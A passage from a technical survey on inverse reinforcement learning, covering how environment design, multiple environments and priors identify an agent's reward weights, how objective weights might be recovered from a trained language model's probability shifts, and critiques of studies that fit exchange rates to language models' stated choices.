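Reducing the volume of the consistent set can waste experiments on rewards that never affect a decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment in which they expect their current estimate to perform worst. Their example uses mazes with three goals and some lava squares. In a fixed maze, the expert keeps going to the nearest goal, so the observer never learns about the other two. After three rounds, each with a new maze, their algorithm had found all three goals and most of the lava.

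*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for an entropy-regularised agent whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm warms up by collecting demonstrations in each environment in turn, then picks whichever environment would add the most information about the weights that matter for behaviour across the set. After the warm-up, the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up.

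There may be a further loss in an environment outside the set if behaviour there depends on some aspect of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. Selecting environments better or collecting more demonstrations from the same set can't reduce this loss.

How much careful selection helps depends on how the environments differ. Villin and colleagues generated sets of 10 random environments with 20 states each, collected 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments:

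| How the observer chose | Environments all about equally different | Some much more different than others |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes from using more than one environment, while in the second column the choice of environments also matters. The warm-up that the proof requires made the results slightly worse in both cases. In a separate test with 100 mazes, the version without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100.

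The algorithm often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues see their method's tendency to avoid such mazes as an advantage, but a blocked maze can be informative if the agent is entropy-regularised. If it wanders evenly over the open squares, they must all have the same reward. A perfect optimiser could do anything in such a maze, so we would learn nothing from its behaviour.

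### Two environments for an entropy-regularised agent

When the objectives are unknown, a single environment leaves an entropy-regularised agent's value function v completely free, as the previous section showed. A second environment can remove this freedom. Each environment gives its own formula for the same reward, with its own value function. Suppose we change the first value function by w and the second by w̃. The two formulas still agree if

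w(s) − γ × (average of w over the next states) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (average of w̃ over the next states)

for every state and action, where the left side uses the first environment's discount factor and transitions and the right side uses the second's. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if this is possible only when w or w̃ is constant. They prove that watching the agent in two such environments determines the reward up to an added constant, unless no reward fits both policies.

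The environments can differ in their transitions, their discount factors or both. The agent's own patience may be hard to change, but an experimenter can get the effect of a lower discount factor by ending the task at random. If the task has a 10% chance of ending after each step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 acts as if the factor were 0.81.

A second discount factor adds no information in the two-state problem. Let the discount factors be 0.5 and 0.9, let w be 1 in s0 and 0 in s1, and let w̃ be 3 in s0 and 2 in s1. Both sides of the equation are then 0.75 in s0 and −0.25 in s1, whichever action the agent takes. Neither function is constant, so the environments are not value-distinguishing. The agent can't affect which state comes next, so its discount factor doesn't affect its choices, and its behaviour can't show how much better it is to be in s1 than in s0.

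Rolland and colleagues turn Cao and colleagues' condition into a rank test in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, let T_a and T̃_a be the transition matrices in the first and second environments, and let γ and γ̃ be the corresponding discount factors. The test matrix has one block row for each action, with I − γT_a and I − γ̃T̃_a side by side. With n states, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factor differs, it is enough that the matrix formed by stacking the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others has rank n − 1.

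In the two-state problem, the actions have identical transitions, so the difference between them is a matrix of zeros, which has rank 0 rather than the rank of 1 needed to pass the test. If a1 always moved the agent from s1 to s0, the rank would be 1 and a second discount factor would help. The second discount factor would also help an observer who knows the objectives and is watching a perfect optimiser, because the price in s1 would be 3.63 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 3.23 at 0.9. An agent that refused the first price and accepted the second would have a rate between 3.23 and 3.63.

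Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Two almost identical environments can pass it, but small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the estimated reward. Cao and colleagues recommend measuring this sensitivity by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. Errors in the estimated transitions can also make the estimated matrix pass when the true one would fail, and Rolland and colleagues give a margin that rules this out.

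The test was applied to a grid of 100 squares where the agent sometimes moves at random. Observing the agent with random moves 20% of the time and again with 40% identified the reward up to a constant. Changing the discount factor while keeping the randomness the same also worked.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, no number of environments is enough to identify the full reward. A farmer's choices can show which crops she prefers to plant in the rain, but not how much she likes rain, because nothing she does affects it. In the two-state problem, the whole state changes on its own.

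Knowing the objectives can make their weights identifiable even when the environments differ too little to identify an unrestricted reward. Rolland and colleagues model a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states and two environments, identifying an unrestricted reward would require the matrix to have rank 799, but its rank is only 552. When they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the extended matrix has the required rank of 803 and the three weights are identified exactly.

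An observer who has watched an agent in two environments and only wants to predict its behaviour in a third may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the first two environments gives the right policy in the third if and only if watching the agent in the third would add no information about the reward. Their condition compares the ranks of two matrices, so the observer can check it without watching the agent there. In a windy grid with 400 states, they watched experts under four wind distributions. This did not fully identify the reward, but it was enough to predict behaviour under other wind distributions.

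### Another agent as the environment

Other agents are also part of an agent's environment, so changing what they do changes the trade-offs it faces. Suppose a second player secretly sets the s1 reward for a0 to either (6, 1) or (10, 1), with equal probability. The first player knows the odds but must act before learning which reward was set. The expected reward for a0 is (8, 1), so choosing a1 involves a trade-off of 3, which neither reward would produce on its own.

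Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a mix of actions and an entropy-regularised follower responds. The leader knows the features of the follower's reward but not their weights. If the follower has m actions, its response to a fixed mix gives at most m − 1 equations for the weights. They prove that in some games, no fixed mix lets the leader find a near-optimal strategy, even with unlimited observations, because for each mix the follower responds the same way under two sets of weights that require different strategies.

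A leader who varies the mix can avoid this problem. Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm chooses each new mix to gain as much information as possible about the weights. After a warm-up and K further rounds, the leader's loss is of order d/√K, where d is the number of features. They also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√K rate by more than logarithmic factors.

So halving the leader's loss takes about four times as many observations, whereas Villin and colleagues' guarantee needs only about twice as many. The difference arises because Villin and colleagues score the learned policy on the same reward that the observer is estimating. Near the best policy that score is almost flat, so small errors in the weights lower it very little. The leader, however, has different goals from the follower, so a small mistake about the follower's response can raise the leader's loss in direct proportion.

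Bergerault and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of rangers and poachers. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including methods that observed the two sides playing an equilibrium. The poachers in the simulation didn't know that the patrols were also experiments. A real follower who realised this might mislead the leader on purpose, and the model doesn't allow for that.

### Checking that the weights stay the same

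Combining observations from several environments makes sense only if the agent's weights are the same in all of them. Amin and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. In their example, a person brings the same concerns about health, money and morality to every task in a working day, and only the task reward changes. But a driver may well value time more on the way to work than on holiday, and an observer who pools the two kinds of trip would be combining behaviour produced by different weights.

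If the agent's weights differ between environments, the limits from those environments may contradict each other. An agent that refuses to give up 3 units of one objective for one unit of another has a rate of at most 3 in that environment. If it gives up 3.5 units in a second environment, its rate there is at least 3.5. No single rate satisfies both limits, so the consistent set is empty.

Searching by halving can never produce this warning. Every price lies inside the range that fits the earlier answers, so some rates remain possible whichever answer the agent gives. Suppose the agent's rate is 2.3 when it refuses the first price of 3, and the rate then rises to 4. The agent will pay the next four prices, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875. The observer will report a rate between 2.875 and 3, which the agent never had, because later answers can't raise the upper limit set by the first one.

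The observer can check for this by offering a last price outside the final range. In this example, the agent would pay 3.5, which contradicts its earlier refusal. Repeating an old price is a weaker test, because an agent that refuses 3 and later pays 3 could have a rate of exactly 3.

Offered rates outside the range can also expose an agent whose own exchange rate depends on the environment. Suppose an agent starts in s0 and picks the deterministic policy with the highest V1 × V2. It accepts the rate of 1 in s0. In s1 it refuses every rate above 0.5, because a high rate also means that a0 yields more of objective 1. Searching between 1 and 5 would give a range of 1 to 1.125 without revealing the problem. Offering 0.9 in s1 would reveal it, since the agent would refuse that rate while still accepting 1 in s0.

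A change stays hidden if the old and new rates fall between the same two prices, as with a move from 1.1 to 4.9 in the original environment.

The number of ways to check whether an entropy-regularised agent had the same reward in two environments depends on how many actions it has. Two environments with 10 states and 2 actions give 20 independent numbers, and an unrestricted reward has 19 unknowns once we ignore the added constant. If the environments are value-distinguishing, that leaves only one number for the check. With 5 actions there would be 80 numbers and 49 unknowns, so a change in reward would be much easier to detect. Knowing the objectives also helps, because it leaves only a few weights to estimate.

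An empty set may mean that the agent's weights changed, that it made mistakes, or that it follows a rule other than a weighted sum. Returning the agent to the first environment helps to separate these explanations. If its original behaviour comes back every time, the environment is probably affecting its choices. If not, the weights may have drifted over time.

### Priors in place of more data

When the weights change over time, an observer can add assumptions about how they change. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) try two such assumptions for an entropy-regularised agent in a task of fixed length.

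Under the sparsity prior, the reward changes as few times as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the last step until no single reward fits all the steps in the current period, then marks a change and starts a new period. This provably gives the smallest number of changes that can explain the behaviour.

The timing of the changes is less certain. In the price search above, the agent refuses 3, pays four lower prices and then pays 3.5. One change is enough to explain this, and the backward method places it right after the first choice. But an agent whose rate was 2.9 and rose to 4 just before the last choice would have made the same choices.

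The method also misses changes when data are scarce, because a wider margin of error lets one reward fit for longer. Shehab and colleagues tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five real changes. It found all five from the exact policy and from 8 million recordings. On average, it found 3.5 with 1 million recordings and 1.1 with 200,000. If the method finds no changes, the observer may therefore just have too little data to detect them.

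The rank prior allows the reward to change at every step but assumes that it is always a weighted sum of the same few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. If the rewards at each time are the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the singular values instead. In the test, the agent's preferences for a home square and a water square changed over time. In two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave, the learned rewards predicted the agent's behaviour almost as well as the true rewards did.

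However, the rank prior can't identify the objectives, because infinitely many combinations of features and weights can produce the same rewards. To compare their results with the truth, Shehab and colleagues had to align the recovered features with the real home and water features. An observer who doesn't already know the objectives can't do this, and so can't interpret the weights on the recovered features as the agent's exchange rates.

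## Applying the procedure to a trained language model

Developers often train a language model on several scores at once. One scoring program might rate how helpful each response is and another how harmless, and the developer rewards the model with a weighted sum of the two ratings. An outsider who can rate responses the same way may want to recover the weights from the trained model.

The training objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically a copy of the language model from before this stage of training. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the top-scoring response. The penalty keeps other responses in use, and the change in each response's probability shows how much reward it received.

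### The reward behind a change in probability

Let π(o | p) be the probability that the trained model gives response o to prompt p, and let π_ref(o | p) be the same probability for the reference model. In the objective that Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use for training, the model maximises

average reward − β × Σ π(o | p) log [π(o | p) / π_ref(o | p)]

where the sum covers every possible response and β is the penalty coefficient. The logarithm is the response's log-ratio. It is positive if training made the response more likely and negative if training made it less likely.

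At the optimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from response b to response a can't improve the objective, and neither can moving it back. Per unit of probability moved, the average reward changes by R(a) − R(b), and the penalty changes by β times the difference between the two log-ratios. These changes must be equal, so reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt:

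R(p, o) = β log [π(o | p) / π_ref(o | p)] + c(p)

If the reference model gave every response the same probability, this would be the softmax formula with temperature β. The trained model is therefore an entropy-regularised agent that starts from the reference model's probabilities instead of equal ones.

The constant c(p) differs between prompts, so log-ratios are only comparable within a prompt. Take a prompt with two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, and measure rewards in units of β. A response with reward 1 has a log-ratio of 0.38 if the alternative has reward 0, but −0.62 if the alternative has reward 2. An outsider who compared log-ratios across prompts would wrongly conclude that the response's reward had changed. For the same reason, nobody can recover the weight on an objective that depends only on the prompt.

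### Recovering the weights from two pairs

Subtracting one response's log-ratio from another's removes the constant. With helpfulness as objective 1 and harmlessness as objective 2, each pair of responses to the same prompt gives one equation:

w1 × (difference in helpfulness) + w2 × (difference in harmlessness) = β × (difference in log-ratio)

The outsider needs both models' probabilities to do this. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

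Here are two pairs, which can come from different prompts:

| Pair | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in harmlessness | Difference in log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C minus D | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

If the reference model was twice as likely to give A as B, the trained model is only about 1.2 times as likely. In the second pair, training multiplied the odds of C over D by about 7.4. The equations are

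2 w1 − w2 = −0.5β

w1 + w2 = 2β

Adding them gives 3 w1 = 1.5β. So w1 is 0.5β, w2 is 1.5β and the exchange rate is 3. The model gives up 3 points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness, in the units of the two scores. The directions of the changes alone would have shown only that the rate is above 2, because training moved probability from A to B.

A third pair of responses provides a check. If one response is 3 points more helpful and 1 point less harmless than the other, training should have left the odds between them unchanged. Even an unsupported response, which no weights would make the best choice, gives a usable equation, because the penalty keeps the model's probability of giving it above zero.

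### Where the calculation goes wrong

The two pairs must involve different trade-offs. If the second pair had score differences of (4, −2), its log-ratio difference would be −1. Its equation would be the first one doubled, so any exchange rate above 2 would fit both. Nearly proportional pairs are almost as bad. With differences of (2, −1) and (2, −0.9), the true log-ratio differences are −0.5 and −0.35. If the outsider measures the second as −0.45, the solution is w1 = 0, which gives helpfulness no weight.

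If a developer releases only the final model, the outsider doesn't know the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the outsider assumes that the reference model was equally likely to give either response in each pair, when in fact it was 2.7 times as likely to give A as B. The trained model is 1.6 times as likely to give A as B, so the outsider calculates the first log-ratio difference as 0.5 instead of −0.5, and the exchange rate as 1.4 instead of 3. If the developer has released two models trained from the same hidden reference, the outsider can divide one model's probabilities by the other's, which cancels out the reference. This shows how the weights, divided by each model's own penalty coefficient, differ between the two models, but not what they are in either model.

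Leaving out an objective also changes the estimated weights. Suppose the developer also rewarded brevity with a weight of 0.5β, and A scores one point lower than B on brevity. Brevity then accounts for the entire log-ratio difference of −0.5 in the first pair. If C and D are equally brief, the real weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are 0.67β and 1.33β, a rate of 2. The two-objective model still fits both pairs perfectly. It would fail on the third pair above if those responses were equally brief, because it predicts a log-ratio difference of 0 and the actual difference would be 0.67. But no number of pairs can reveal a missing objective if its score differences are always the same linear combination of the differences on the listed objectives.

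Training may stop before the model reaches the optimum. If every log-ratio has moved half as far as it eventually would, both weights come out half as large and the exchange rate is still 3. But progress can be uneven. If the second pair has reached only 1.0 of its final 2.0 while the first has already reached −0.5, the exchange rate comes out as 5. The formula also assumes this particular penalty, and a different one would give different weights, just as a different noise model does for other agents.

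### Working from samples or comparisons

An outsider may be able to collect responses from both models without seeing any probabilities. In that case, the outsider can take one response from each model to the same prompt and ask which scores predict where a response came from. For two responses a and b, the odds that a is the trained model's response are

[π(a | p) × π_ref(b | p)] / [π(b | p) × π_ref(a | p)]

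The logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two log-ratios. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no labels, therefore recovers the weights, in units of β, from the score differences. In the example, C comes from the trained model 88% of the time when the models' two responses are C and D, and A comes from it 38% of the time when they are A and B.

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) apply the same kind of regression to people's comparisons of two options. They assume that the log-odds of preferring one option are proportional to the weighted difference between the options' return vectors, that the same weights apply to all the comparisons, and that the differences point in enough directions to separate the objectives. They show that, with d objectives, about d/ε² comparisons, times a factor for the required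 confidence, are enough for an error of order ε, and they give a matching lower bound.

The paper describes the objectives as hidden, but its proof sketch uses the differences in return as inputs to the regression, so it treats the objectives as known. The comparisons alone couldn't reveal the objectives, because a person with fixed weights on several objectives gives the same answers as a person with a single objective that combines them.

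Drago and colleagues avoid reducing everything to one score by letting people call two options incomparable. They require this answer to be the most likely one when each option is far better than the other on a different objective. This makes the calculation harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets this requirement and a few other basic ones has a convex error function for every answer.

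### Rewards inferred from trained models

Published attempts to infer a language model's reward from its behaviour mostly use a single objective, and they describe the reward using the model's internal features instead of named scores.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a wide margin. The inferred rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than guessing.

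Training a new model on an inferred reward also worked. On one set of prompts, the 70-million-parameter model produced toxic text 12.4% of the time before training, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the inferred one. But the method did not identify the weights. It produced 60 reward models, one after each pass of training, and eight of those with similarly high accuracy scored the same kinds of text quite differently. Some mainly penalised toxicity, while others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a user can pick the reward that suits the task. That makes sense for training a new model, but not for finding out which reward the original developer used.

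Bou and colleagues tried to measure the ambiguity. They trained seven models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the reward and a penalty for diverging from the reference model. For each prompt, they compared a response from the trained model with one from the untrained baseline. This is the sampling method described above if the baseline is also the reference model. They then estimated a probability distribution over the weights on hundreds or thousands of internal features.

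Bou and colleagues compared one round of estimation with five for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, starting each new round from the previous round's result. The log-determinant, which measures the volume of plausible weights on a logarithmic scale, fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. Accuracy at telling the two responses apart stayed about the same, at 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five. They take the smaller volume as evidence that they had reduced non-identifiability.

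That conclusion doesn't follow. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so dividing the data into rounds can't resolve an ambiguity. Their approximation also treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. If two features always take the same value, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Suppose each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data determine the sum to within about 0.1. Each weight then still has a standard deviation of about 0.7, but the approximation would give 0.1. With more data, the volume of the approximate posterior would keep shrinking even though the individual weights remained unidentified.

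The behavioural tests are better evidence that the inferred reward is useful. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original classifier did. Bou and colleagues also inferred a helpfulness reward with about 73% accuracy, but they never trained a model on both rewards together and left multiple objectives to future work. The study therefore doesn't estimate the relative weights of the two objectives.

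*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies the softmax formula to a model that acts in an environment. It predicts each action from the value of the state the action leads to, where the value is a weighted sum of features taken from the model's activations. The fit can show which states the model tends to choose. But the fitted weights can't be read as exchange rates between objectives, because a state's value may include expected future gains and the features aren't separate objectives.

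### Coefficients, fitted weights and stated exchange rates

A model's objective weights can mean the coefficients its developers set, the weights that best explain its outputs, or the exchange rates implied by its answers to questions about its preferences, and these can all differ.

Developers set the coefficients as part of the training set-up. For a reading task, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues gave the final answer three times the weight of each supporting paragraph the model had to find. An outsider's fitted weights should have the same ratio if the model reached the optimum of the penalised objective and the outsider has the right reference model, a full list of objectives, and scores in the developers' units.

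Some training methods break this link. Under GRPO, the most variable rewards can dominate, whatever coefficients the developer sets. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, warns of this too. *GDPO* (2026) identifies a further problem with standardising the summed rewards. If one of two responses earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their totals of 0 and 1 become −1 and 1. If the other earns two rewards, the totals of 0 and 2 also become −1 and 1, so the second reward makes no difference. *GDPO* proposes standardising each reward separately, which gives the response with both rewards twice the advantage it would get for one, before a final rescaling across the whole batch.

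A trained language model may not have a single set of objective weights to recover. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose a method that draws new objective weights at random throughout training and rewards the model for producing several responses that suit different weights. A single set of weights fitted to the outputs would describe an average of responses that the model was trained to make different.

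There is less reason to expect stated exchange rates to match either of the others. When a model answers "A" or "B" to a question about two outcomes, training has rewarded such answers for how helpful or harmless they were as responses, not for the outcomes they described. The rates would match only if the model applied the same trade-off when evaluating a described outcome as when writing a response. A researcher could test this by training a small model with known coefficients and measuring all three quantities for the same pair of objectives.

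### Exchange rates from stated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers then gave each outcome a normally distributed utility and fitted its mean and variance to the choices. Larger models were more consistent. For the largest, the chance of a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1%.

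To find exchange rates, they varied the quantities, for example the number of people saved in each country, and fitted a curve for each good X:

utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

If two goods have the same a, then N units of the first are worth as much as M units of the second when N/M = exp[(b₂ − b₁)/a]. With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 between b₂ and b₁ means an exchange rate of 10 to 1, and a gap of 1.8 means a rate of about 6 to 1. Fairly small changes in utility therefore produce large changes in the rate. If the goods have different values of a, the rate also depends on the quantities.

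The best-known result in "Utility Engineering" is that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Changing the scale or zero point of the utilities doesn't affect this figure, so the model's answers identify it if the assumptions about the noise in those answers and the shape of the utility curve are right. Most of the criticism is about what the figure means.

A model might read the question as asking which piece of news it would rather hear. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is simply good. The same news about someone in the United States also suggests an unusual outbreak, so a model could prefer the first without valuing Nigerian lives more. When one critic reran the experiment with the original wording, GPT-4o's rate was about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. The rate fell to 1.7 when each option also listed who would die.

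The first author replied that the wording deliberately asked about the state of the world implied by each piece of news, and that adding the deaths changes those states. The first author also accepted that the models have no single utility function, and reported that the rates move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before answering. These points support using the original figure as a measurement of answers to one type of question, but not as a general exchange rate between lives.

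*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects to forcing a model to choose. GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally when it could give a neutral answer, but ranked them when given a four-point scale with no neutral option. Defenders of forced choice point out that if an indifferent model always answers "A", averaging over both orders of the options will show it choosing each outcome half the time. But a neutral answer may also reflect a preferential gap rather than indifference, in which case adding one more life to one side might not change the answer.

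Consistent rankings also don't guarantee consistent amounts, which an exchange rate needs. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $30 for one item and $20 for another, the person should want at least $10 to swap the first for the second. They tested relationships like this and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. This doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, because the models were judging someone else's preferences, but it shows why a study of exchange rates should test the amounts as well as the order.

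*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model's stated preferences affect the quality of its work. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer.

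| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result is 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with chance. The other rows rule out some simple explanations. The models could write better when told to, the judges could detect the difference, and describing a harmful outcome made the writing worse.

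This experiment doesn't show that the exchange rates between outcomes are wrong. A model could value one outcome ten times as much as another and still put almost no weight on either when deciding how well to write an essay. Stated preferences may also matter more for some behaviours than for others. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted what they advised on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.
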